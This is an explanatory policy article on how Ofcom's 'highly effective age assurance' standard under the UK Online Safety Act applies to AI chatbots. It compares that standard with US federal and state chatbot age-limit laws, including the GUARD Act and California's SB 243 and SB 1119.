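# Ofcom's age-check rules as a precedent for AI chatbot age limits

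## What do Ofcom's rules require, and what makes an age check "highly effective"?

The Online Safety Act 2023, the United Kingdom's main law on harmful material online, places duties on companies that run websites and apps. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces those duties. Since 2025 the Act has required many of these companies to use age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range, whether by documents, estimation or inference. The check must be "highly effective". Parliament put that phrase in the Act, and Ofcom decides in practice what satisfies it. The standard first applied to pornography sites, but the UK government is now extending the system to AI chatbots, and American legislators are writing chatbot age limits of their own.

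### Two routes to a compulsory check

Part 5 of the Act covers services that publish their own pornography. Since 17 January 2025 they have had to use highly effective age assurance so that children are "not normally able to encounter" it.

Part 3 covers search engines and user-to-user services, on which users can encounter content that other users have posted or shared. Since 25 July 2025, user-to-user services within the children's duties have had to use highly effective age assurance to keep children from primary priority content, the Act's most restricted category for children. This category covers pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The requirement does not apply to any kind of primary priority content that a service's terms ban for everyone. A forum that bans all of it therefore does not have to use highly effective age assurance, though it still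 has to protect children in other ways.

The children's duties apply to any Part 3 service "likely to be accessed by children", which includes most services meant for adults. Every Part 3 service had to assess by 16 April 2025 whether children could access it. A provider may conclude that they cannot only if it uses age assurance that normally keeps them out. Ofcom decided that only highly effective age assurance counts, so an adults-only clause in the terms of service is not enough. A provider without such checks must then assess whether its service has, or is likely to attract, a significant number of child users. In *Age Assurance and Children's Access* (2025), the statement that explains these decisions, Ofcom expected most services without such checks to fall under the children's duties.

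The duties come from the Act. In its Protection of Children Codes of Practice, Ofcom recommends measures for meeting them, and a provider that adopts those measures counts as complying. A provider may use other measures instead but must keep a record of them. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act sets no general minimum age for using the internet, a social network or a chatbot. It restricts what under-18s may encounter. Platforms set the familiar "13 and over" rule in their own terms of service.

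### The four criteria

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance for Part 3 services* (2025) distinguishes the method, such as a face scan, from the process, which runs from the user's first click to the decision whether to let that user in. The process as a whole must be highly effective at telling children from adults, and Ofcom judges it by technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness.

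Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age under test conditions. For a method that gives a yes or no, Ofcom suggests looking at the rates of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For one that gives an age, it suggests measures such as the standard deviation of the results. Ofcom tightened this criterion after consultation, and providers now need test results showing that the method works. The draft could have been read to mean that testing alone was enough.

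Robustness is how well an age check works outside the laboratory, where the light may be poor, the camera cheap and some users trying to cheat. Ofcom accepts that some children will get through, but it expects providers to deal with the tricks that children can easily find and might reasonably be expected to try. Providers can do this with, for example, liveness detection (software that confirms a real person is in front of the camera) or a one-time passcode that shows a phone number belongs to the person entering it. They should not point users towards a virtual private network, or VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country. One of Ofcom's examples of failure is a face scan that a child can pass by uploading a still picture of an adult.

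To be reliable, an age check should give the same result for the same input, and the evidence behind the result should be trustworthy. The first requirement mainly concerns machine learning, because a bank record gives the same answer every time, while a machine learning system can perform worse as its users come to differ from the people in its training data.

The fairness criterion concerns errors that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Ofcom acknowledged that the performance of face scans varies with skin tone, sex and country of birth, drawing on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on vendors' own figures. It expects providers to use systems trained and tested on diverse data and to compare error rates between groups. Ofcom deals with adults who have no passport under a separate principle of accessibility, which providers should "consider".

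A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a credit card check gives the same result each time, but it also passes a child who has borrowed the card.

### What Ofcom accepts and what it rules out

Ofcom lists seven methods as capable of being highly effective at separating adults from children.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Open banking | With the user's consent, a bank confirms whether the user is over 18, without passing on the birth date |
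| Photo-ID matching | The system compares an identity document with an image of the user captured at the time of upload |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a live image of a face |
| Mobile network checks | UK networks filter out adult sites until a customer proves adulthood; the check looks at whether the filter is off |
| Credit card checks | UK issuers give credit cards only to adults, so the issuer's approval of a valid card is evidence of age |
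| Email-based age estimation | Software looks at where else the user has used an email address, such as with a mortgage lender |
| Digital identity services | The user proves age once and can then share only that attribute with other services |

Ofcom's list of methods is open-ended, and using a method on it does not guarantee that an age check is highly effective. Yoti, a company that sells age checks, asked Ofcom for firmer wording. Ofcom changed "could be" to "capable of being", explaining that no method is inherently highly effective and that effectiveness depends on how a provider implements it. Yoti also doubted that credit card and mobile network checks belonged on the list without further authentication. Ofcom kept both, partly because the French regulator Arcom had reached a similar view of credit cards, but added that providers must check that the card or phone belongs to the user.

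Self-declaration, in which users state their age or birth date without proof, does not count as age assurance under the Act. Ofcom also rules out debit cards and other payment methods open to under-18s, along with contract terms, disclaimers and content warnings.

Other methods considered during the consultation did not make Ofcom's list. Credit reference checks, the electoral roll and age tokens bought in shops typically cannot tie the details to the person using them, so Ofcom would accept them only in combination with a stronger method. Parental consent was left out because, although a parent's involvement may show that a user is a child, its absence does not show that the user is an adult. The list also omits age inference, which estimates age from a user's behaviour and account data.

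### The challenge age

Age estimates have some error, so a system that admits anyone who looks 18 will admit many 16-year-olds. Ofcom therefore recommends setting a "challenge age" above the legal age. Anyone who appears younger than the challenge age must prove their age by a second method. British shops do the same with alcohol, asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The chance that someone passes is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (pass mark − true age) ÷ 2.5. For a 16-year-old and a pass mark of 18, that value is 0.8, so the child passes about 21% of the time. Raising the mark to 25 increases the value to 3.6 and cuts the pass rate to about 0.02%. However, about 98% of 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds would then fall below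 the mark and have to take a second check.

So young adults who take a face scan will usually need a second check. Ofcom doesn't set a challenge age, because the right one depends on how accurate the system is. Yoti told the regulator that a challenge age of 23 would let through fewer than 0.5% of 15- to 17-year-olds, and that 25 would let through fewer than 0.2%. The Children's Commissioner for England wanted 25 or 30. Another respondent warned that a challenge age as high as 33 would annoy some adults into using VPNs. iProov, another vendor, objected that a second check gives attackers another target.

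### The argument over numbers

The four criteria don't include a figure that a provider has to reach. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell these checks, proposed that a highly effective system should keep more than 95% of under-18s, and more than 99% of under-16s, away from primary priority content. In a statement covered in Biometric Update's *'Highly effective age assurance' poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA*, it argued that without such thresholds there would be a "race to the bottom", with less scrupulous platforms recording that in their opinion stopping 70% of children was highly effective.

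The association has a commercial interest, but the NSPCC, a children's charity, also suggested 95%. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which tests such products, proposed 99% accuracy. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, preferred an assessment based on several criteria to a threshold for accuracy alone.

Ofcom replied that there was not yet enough evidence to set a numerical target. Face-scan results vary with image quality, expression, sex and skin tone, so the same product can score differently in two tests. The industry had no agreed test for comparing methods fairly, and setting a figure too early might exclude methods that were still improving. Ofcom also argued that no single target could capture all four criteria.

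That is a good reason to distrust any particular percentage, but a weaker answer to the complaint about enforcement. Ofcom can reject a platform's opinion that 70% is enough, but it has to argue the point from the criteria, and an honest provider cannot know beforehand exactly what Ofcom will accept. A number would not necessarily make the standard stricter, though. With the illustrative errors above, a challenge age of 22, three years below the one used in shops, would let through about 2% of 17-year-olds and 0.3% of 15-year-olds. Those rates are within both of the association's limits, leaving aside cheating and mistakes at the second check.

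Ofcom has never ruled out numerical thresholds. Early in 2025 one of its officials said they "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*.

### Proving that someone is 16

The seven methods check whether a user is over 18, but the planned ban on social media for under-16s would require checking whether a user is at least 16. In June 2026 the technology secretary wrote to Ofcom on behalf of DSIT, the government's technology department, asking what highly effective age assurance would look like at 16. Ofcom published its answer, *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), on 29 October.

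Ofcom named four methods for the under-16 social media ban: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ofcom names four age checks for the UK's under-16 social media ban*, reported that credit card, mobile network and email-based checks were left out because they can prove only that a user is 18 or over. They would keep younger children out, but they would also block 16-year-olds who are entitled to an account. A passport or a bank's records contain a date of birth, so they can be used to check for any minimum age. Platforms could still offer the three omitted methods to adults, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*, and some existing users may need no new check if the service already holds reliable information about their age.

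The age-check industry had hoped the assessment would go further. At the time of the request, Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what highly effective age assurance* raised the possibility of a statistical baseline for accuracy, but neither Stanciuc nor Jackson reports that the assessment includes one.

Checks at 16 are also harder for the people they are supposed to let in. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90% have a bank account. According to Stanciuc, all four methods need some form of photo ID, so the roughly 6% without photo ID would have to get it. Facial age estimation does not help much, because its margin of error is a few years and Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. With a challenge age of 20 and the same illustrative errors as before, about 2% of 15-year-olds would get through and about 88% of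 17-year-olds would need a document.

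## How do the British rules reach AI chatbots?

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Online Safety Act has no separate rules for chatbots. It covers a chatbot if the chatbot fits one of the kinds of service the Act already regulates. Ofcom's explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) describes these. If people can use the chatbot to share messages, images or other material with each other, it is a user-to-user service. If it searches more than one website or database to answer a question, it is a search service. If it publishes pornographic images, video or audio, the age-check duty in Part 5 applies.

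A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. An AI companion, meaning a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship, can easily be built this way, with one user talking to one invented character, the model replying without a web search, and nobody else seeing the replies. Even a sexual companion may fall outside the Act if it produces only text, because Ofcom's description of the pornography rules mentions images, video and audio but not text.

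Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot writes. In an update on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Part 3 duties on illegal content and protecting children apply to AI output only when users share it with each other or come across it in or via search results. Part 3 does not apply to a one-to-one reply that is neither shared with other users nor found in or via search results, but Part 5 may apply if the reply is pornographic.

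The rules can therefore apply to some answers in a conversation but not others. Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder. If the chatbot answers from a web search, the answer is probably search content, and the provider has child-safety duties over it. If it gives the same answer from its training alone, those duties probably don't apply.

In July 2026, the government's response to a national consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), said that the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most, and that these chatbots must act on content harmful to children, such as instructions for eating disorders. The claim about coverage is plausible, since popular general-purpose chatbots search the web and Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) classes ChatGPT as a form of AI search. But Ofcom reads the Act as requiring chatbots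 to act on eating-disorder content only in answers that involve searching or sharing.

The Act's compulsory age check also does not apply to search services, so a homework chatbot that the Act covers only as a search service can admit a 10-year-old without checking their age.

### The enforcement cases

Of the three Ofcom cases most relevant to chatbots, one ended in a fine and the other two have no outcome yet.

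Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that turned ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The site is an image generator, not a chatbot, but the same pornography rules apply to both. According to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), the regulator opened the case on 9 May 2025 because the site did not appear to have a highly effective age check. The company then failed to answer a formal demand for information. On 20 November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for lacking the age check and £5,000 for not responding to the demand. Itai Tech paid, and it blocked visitors with UK internet addresses instead of introducing an age check. Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

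On the same day, Ofcom opened a case against Novi, which runs an AI companion service at joi.com. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) put the site's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom suspects that Novi lacks a highly effective age check to keep children from pornography, and that it may not have carried out and recorded the required assessment of whether children can access the site.

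Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites section 12, which applies to user-to-user services, so the regulator seems to think that users of joi.com can encounter material from other users. In the Itai Tech case, Ofcom relied instead on section 81, which covers services that publish their own pornography. A decision in the Novi case would show how Ofcom applies its standard to an AI companion, but the case was still open in June 2026, and there has been no sign of an outcome since.

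The best-known case concerns X, the social network, and Grok, a chatbot made by xAI that people can use either on X or separately. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok's account on X to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom could investigate X because it is a user-to-user service. In its February update, Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rule on age checks for pornography.

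The X investigation remains open, but it no longer covers child protection. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes a fault the regulator found in X's age checks. In certain circumstances, accounts without proof of age could still reach pornography that should have been restricted. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and set the child-safety duties aside without making any findings, though it may return to them. It hoped to publish another update before the end of 2026.

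### Two new powers

In February 2026, weeks after the Grok case began, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, set out plans to amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that the government could require chatbots outside the Online Safety Act to protect their users from illegal content. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, and that these would complicate a law that was already too prescriptive.

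The bill became law on 29 April (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026) and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, this section lets ministers extend the Act to illegal AI-generated content and to the use of AI services for "priority offences", which include sharing intimate images without consent. The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so a provider could no longer avoid regulation by limiting its chatbot to one-to-one conversations. Because the power covers only illegal content and conduct, it would not help with material that is legal for adults but bad for children, such as tips on extreme dieting.

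Ministers have a second power for that, which became law on the same day. Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets the secretary of state make regulations requiring internet services to prevent or restrict access by children up to a specified age. The regulations can apply to a whole service or a single feature, and can limit how long and at what times of day a child uses it. They can also set out the steps providers must take to comply, which could include checking ages.

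The government preferred this open-ended power to a House of Lords plan that, according to DLA Piper (2026), would have mandated age verification and effectively barred under-16s from certain services. The power lets ministers respond to new products without another Act, but it leaves most of the important decisions to them. Regulations under section 214A can amend or repeal Acts of Parliament. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that one critic objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers in the government's plans for AI-generated content.

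### What ministers have decided

Section 214A requires ministers to use the power as they think appropriate after a specific consultation, which the government had launched on 2 March and which drew 116,211 responses. On 15 June the government announced its main decisions in a progress statement, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The biggest was the under-16 social media ban.

Chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships will be closed to under-18s. General-purpose chatbots will have no minimum age, but users will have to prove they are over 18 before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction. The plan covers sexual role-play, so it could reach the text-only companions that the existing pornography rules appear to miss.

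Over 90% of the parents and 66% of the children who answered the consultation supported a minimum age for chatbots, although they are not a representative sample. DSIT instead tied its limit to sexual features, so a companion chatbot that offers friendship without them would stay open to children of any age.

In July DSIT added that chatbots will have to interrupt under-18s with compulsory breaks at regular intervals. Ministers will consult experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner, on how often the breaks should happen and how long they should last. The government also promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, with a ban for children as a possible last resort. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt.

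The breaks are harder to apply than the sexual-content limit. A provider can keep sexual features switched off until a user proves their age, and everyone else can carry on as before. But to give breaks only to under-18s, it has to know which of its ordinary users are under 18, and general-purpose chatbots are supposed to have no age gate. The provider could estimate ages less intrusively or interrupt everyone who has not proved they are an adult. The July response does not specify which.

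DSIT says that highly effective age assurance "sits at the heart" of its approach to protecting children, and the seven methods on Ofcom's list already suit a limit of 18. But the standard will apply to the newly restricted chatbots and features only once regulations require it. The table shows how far each measure had progressed under the timetable the government published in July.

| Measure | Legal basis | Status |
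|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornographic images, video and audio, including from chatbots | Online Safety Act, Parts 3 and 5 | In force since 2025 |
| Duties on illegal content for all chatbots | Section 216A | Power is law; government promised to act "swiftly" but gave no date |
| Social media ban for under-16s | Section 214A | Announced June 2026; regulations due by the end of 2026, ban due in spring 2027 |
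| Minimum age of 18 for sexualised chatbots and features | Section 214A | Announced June 2026; regulations due by July 2027 |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Section 214A | Announced July 2026; regulations due by July 2027 |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Undecided | Announced July 2026; form still open |

Only part of this timetable is binding. Under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, the timeline in the progress statement must have the first regulations before Parliament within 12 months, by the middle of June 2027. If ministers miss that date, they must explain why, and they then have another six months. Regulations on social media alone would satisfy the requirement. The Act does not bind the government to the July 2027 date for chatbots, which comes from its own promise to introduce further regulations within a year of its response.

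### Harmful content and harmful relationships

The minimum age for sexual chatbots follows the Online Safety Act's existing method, which is to define a category of harmful material and keep children away from it. That method doesn't fit the main worry about companion chatbots, which is emotional dependency, because a child could come to rely on a chatbot through thousands of messages, none of which would break a content rule.

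Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on 24 November 2026. According to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, *Artificial Intimacy* argues that harm may come from the way an interaction with a chatbot develops over time, whatever the individual replies contain. A chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. The group gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. The replies may be unobjectionable, but the child could start relying on them instead of talking to the friends. A filter for banned words would not detect this, so the group wants safety tests to cover long conversations as well as single answers.

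On the same day, Ofcom published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), the results of an August and September survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* puts the adult figure at 64% and adds that 35% of the child users used chatbots daily. (Telecompaper applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age applies it to ages 8 to 17.) Of the child users, 53% mentioned schoolwork, and 9% said they had used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to.

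If the 81% covers the whole age range, about 7% of children online have used a chatbot for company. That figure is a poor measure of harm and could overstate or understate it. Some of those children will have enjoyed a fictional conversation and moved on, while other children who ask a homework chatbot about a friendship may not think of it as company. Still, the figure suggests that a rule covering only apps sold as companions would miss some of the behaviour that worries people.

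The government has a fairly good legal answer to the objection. Section 214A allows regulations to protect children from "a risk of harm (including harm presented by content)", so harm unrelated to content can count too. Ministers must also consider the features of a service that affect how much children use it. That wording would not prevent an age limit on AI companions designed to encourage attachment.

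The government has chosen breaks, though, and these mainly limit the length of a session. A child who confides in a companion for 20 minutes every night might never reach one, while a child revising for an exam might have several in an afternoon. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and a break doesn't make the companion any less like a friend when the child returns. DSIT also doesn't cite any trial of breaks in chatbot use. Its pilots, with around 300 teenagers, tested time limits, curfews and the removal of apps, all for social media.

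The government has some reason to start with a mild measure such as breaks. DSIT describes the evidence on children's development and critical thinking as inconclusive, and chatbots with a human persona can be useful, for example to a child practising a foreign language. Breaks may also help with overuse, a separate concern in the consultation. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. The government has reserved the right to go further, but so far there is little evidence that breaks reduce dependency.

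A stronger rule would need a legal definition of the relationship it was meant to restrict. In June 2026 the IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, published a recommended practice for AI that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user. In Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality*, the chair of the group that wrote the document offered it as a starting point for regulators in the UK and elsewhere. Section 214A allows regulations to refer to published standards. However, the document covers general-purpose AI marketed as assistants and "co-pilots" as well as companions. An age limit with the same scope could shut children out of some chatbots they use for homework, which the government has said it wants to keep open to them.

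## Do US chatbot laws and bills follow the British standard?

Of the main US chatbot measures, only the GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would make users prove they are adults in roughly the way the British rules do. It would ban under-18s from AI companions, but Congress has not passed it. California and New York have chatbot laws that mostly require safeguards and let teenagers use the chatbots.

| Measure | Status | Effect on under-18s | When it applies |
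|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal) | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 | Ban on AI companions | Every user of a companion must prove adulthood |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed the House in June 2026 | Chatbot safeguards | The provider knew, or should have known, that the user was a minor |
| SB 243 (California) | In force | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | The provider knows the user is a minor |
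| SB 1119 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Time limits and alerts to parents | The user is a child |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Same protections as adults | Every user |

### Two approaches in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote at the end of June, when ITIF, a technology think tank, criticized it in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). The Senate does not seem to have voted on it since.

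The House of Representatives preferred safeguards in its KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills that passed 267 to 117 on 29 June. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, reported that the package was unlikely to pass the Senate. In March, Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reported that its chatbot section, the SAFE BOTS Act, would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, to advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting, and not to pose as doctors or therapists.

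Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August a Senate committee advanced four of its own proposals on addictive design and chatbots.

### What the GUARD Act would accept as proof

Hawley's original bill would have required age checks for nearly every chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this would put an age gate on most public-facing AI, and called the result a surveillance and censorship regime. The committee then limited the age checks to AI companions. The bill defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meet one of two tests. The first is that the chatbot keeps expressing affection for the user or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting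 persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

The current text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would stop providers from avoiding age checks by not knowing who their users are. Every user of an AI companion would need an account. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, providers would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults. They would also have to repeat the checks periodically.

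The bill lists several acceptable proofs:

- government identification, or other identification backed by authentic documents
- age information from a bank or credit card account, if it comes from identification the bank has verified
- age information from an operating system or app store account, on the same condition
- any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether someone is an adult.

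Under the bill, ticking a box or typing a birth date is not enough by itself, and Ofcom takes the same position on self-declaration. The bill also distinguishes an age verification "measure" from the "process" that uses it, much as Ofcom separates the method from the whole process. Its list doesn't mention facial age estimation, which would have to qualify under the last item.

The bill's quality test is much less detailed than Ofcom's. A process must determine "with reasonable certainty" whether the user is an adult, which resembles Ofcom's technical accuracy criterion, but the bill doesn't require test results. The rule that bank and app store data must come from verified identification partly covers Ofcom's reliability criterion. For robustness, the bill requires repeat checks and stops a provider from treating someone as an adult just because they share an internet address or a device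 with one. The bill has no equivalent of Ofcom's fairness criterion, because it doesn't address whether a check makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

The original version came a little closer to Ofcom's wording. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) shows that it required a method other than government identification to work "reliably and accurately". The committee's rewrite dropped those words.

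No American body would have Ofcom's role either. The attorney general could write regulations under the GUARD Act, but they could not impose requirements that the Act does not expressly authorise. A regulation setting a challenge age or an accuracy threshold might therefore be open to dispute. Penalties could still reach $250,000 for each violation.

### California and the problem of knowing

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some others. It requires every covered chatbot to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users.

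Other duties in SB 243 apply only when the provider "knows" a user is a minor. The provider must then tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. SB 243 doesn't require the provider to find out anyone's age, so it doesn't list accepted ways to prove it.

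This gives a provider a reason not to ask. Under Ofcom's rules, by contrast, a service can conclude that children are unable to use it only if it has highly effective checks. The federal bills fall between the two. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that "should have known", the test in the SAFE BOTS Act, would probably cover a provider that failed to learn what a reasonably diligent one would have learned. The CHATBOT Act, a separate bill, would count knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A company could satisfy either test without checking everyone's identification, but ignoring a user who keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework would be risky.

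California's Digital Age Assurance Act gives companies knowledge of users' ages in another way, by requiring app developers to request an age signal from the operating system or app store. A developer who receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. As passed in 2025, the law applies from January 2027. Whoever sets up the account on the device can enter the age without proof. Ofcom would call that self-declaration, although a parent entering a child's age has less reason to lie than the child does.

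California nearly adopted a partial ban. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, worried that so broad a restriction could become a total ban for minors, and promised to build on SB 243 instead.

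Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the law imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes providers alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The June version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. That version would also have let parents switch off access for under-16s and required annual independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The analysis does not list a required method of proving age among the bill's duties.

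New York's AI companion law says providers must respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are not talking to a human. These duties apply to users of all ages, so they don't depend on whether the provider knows a user is a minor.

Congress could override all of these state laws. The GUARD Act would preserve state laws that are at least as protective, and the KIDS Act would let states go further than federal law. But in June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was offering to support federal online safety and age verification laws in return for blocking state AI laws. A draft Senate bill in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

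### One 16-year-old, three sets of rules

Suppose an app offers a chatbot that acts as a friend, remembers earlier chats and expresses affection. Adults can turn on sexual role-play. A 16-year-old signs up and enters a birth date that would make her 19.

Under the UK plan, she could talk to the friend, because the app is not mainly sexual. Her false birth date would not unlock the role-play, and a face scan with a challenge age of 25 would almost certainly stop her. She is also supposed to get compulsory breaks if the app detects that she is under 18.

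Under the GUARD Act, she could not use the friend at all. The app would have to get proof that she was an adult before she started, and it would have to freeze any account she already had. But the ban applies when the age check "determines" that someone is a minor. If a reasonable check wrongly passed her, the provider would have a decent argument that it had not broken the ban.

In California she could also talk to the friend. SB 243's special duties towards minors would not apply while the provider believed she was 19. From 2027, an age signal from her phone could change that. If a parent had entered her real age, the provider would count as knowing it, and the duties would apply. If she had set up the phone herself with the same false birth date, the signal would also give a false age.

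SB 243 might not require a provider to block all sexual role-play, even with a user it knows is a minor. The law's sexual-content duty covers images and direct encouragement to engage in sexual conduct, so some text could fall outside it. The British pornography rules now in force appear to have a similar gap.

The GUARD Act is stricter than the UK plan about which chatbots a 16-year-old can use, but less strict about how well the age check has to work.

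### Did American lawmakers borrow from Britain?

There is little documentary evidence that US chatbot laws and bills followed the British standard. The GUARD Act's five findings, which set out why Congress should act, describe harms such as grooming, addiction and self-harm. None mentions Ofcom, the Online Safety Act or any other foreign law.

The sources of California's law are easier to trace, and they are local. The committee analysis describes SB 1119 as building on a ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064. The two dropped the measure after other campaigners objected to it and to how they had proposed it. OpenAI later supported the law. Companies have also influenced other states' bills. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to write safety rules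 that exempt some of their main products.

The clearest official American references to Britain's Online Safety Act are warnings about free speech and privacy more than chatbots. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies that foreign laws, including the Act, might lead them to censor Americans or weaken their privacy. He said that doing so could break US law. The following month the British politician Nigel Farage criticised the Act before the House Judiciary Committee, at a hearing on European threats to American speech.

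Some opponents make the broader complaint that the chatbot bills copy earlier internet rules. ITIF accuses the GUARD Act of "importing the worst features of existing age-verification regimes". Those regimes could include Britain's, but ITIF could equally mean the American state laws on pornography sites. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and argues that many borrow measures, including age verification, that did not work for social media.

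The state pornography laws are a more likely source of the GUARD Act's language. Texas requires pornography sites to use "reasonable age verification methods", which can be government identification or a "commercially reasonable method" based on transaction data. Hawley's original bill also listed government identification first, then allowed "any other commercially reasonable method". Louisiana passed the first of these state laws in 2022, a year before the Online Safety Act. This is an inference from the wording, since the bill doesn't cite Texas or Louisiana either, but its wording is much closer to the state laws than to Ofcom's guidance.

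Australia is another possible model. Since December 2025, it has required major social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep out under-16s. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, providers of some AI companions must also use age assurance before allowing sexually explicit conversations. Australia therefore regulated companions before Britain's planned age limit, with a similar focus on content. A second California law signed in September, AB 1709, also uses the age of 16, requiring social media companies to withhold "addictive" features from anyone younger or exclude them. The shared age is weak evidence that California borrowed from Australia, though, and Britain has also chosen 16 for its own social media ban.

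### The First Amendment

A US law that copied Ofcom's rules would have to survive challenges in court. The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as to produce it, including for minors.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Texas pornography law by six votes to three. The law applies to websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. States can already keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and the majority reasoned that this power includes requiring proof of age, an ordinary way to enforce the limit. Adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid showing their age first. The Court therefore treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

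Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law imposed a content-based burden on speech that adults are entitled to see. The government would then have had to show that it had a compelling interest and that the law was carefully limited to serving it. Kagan thought the Texas law might pass even that test.

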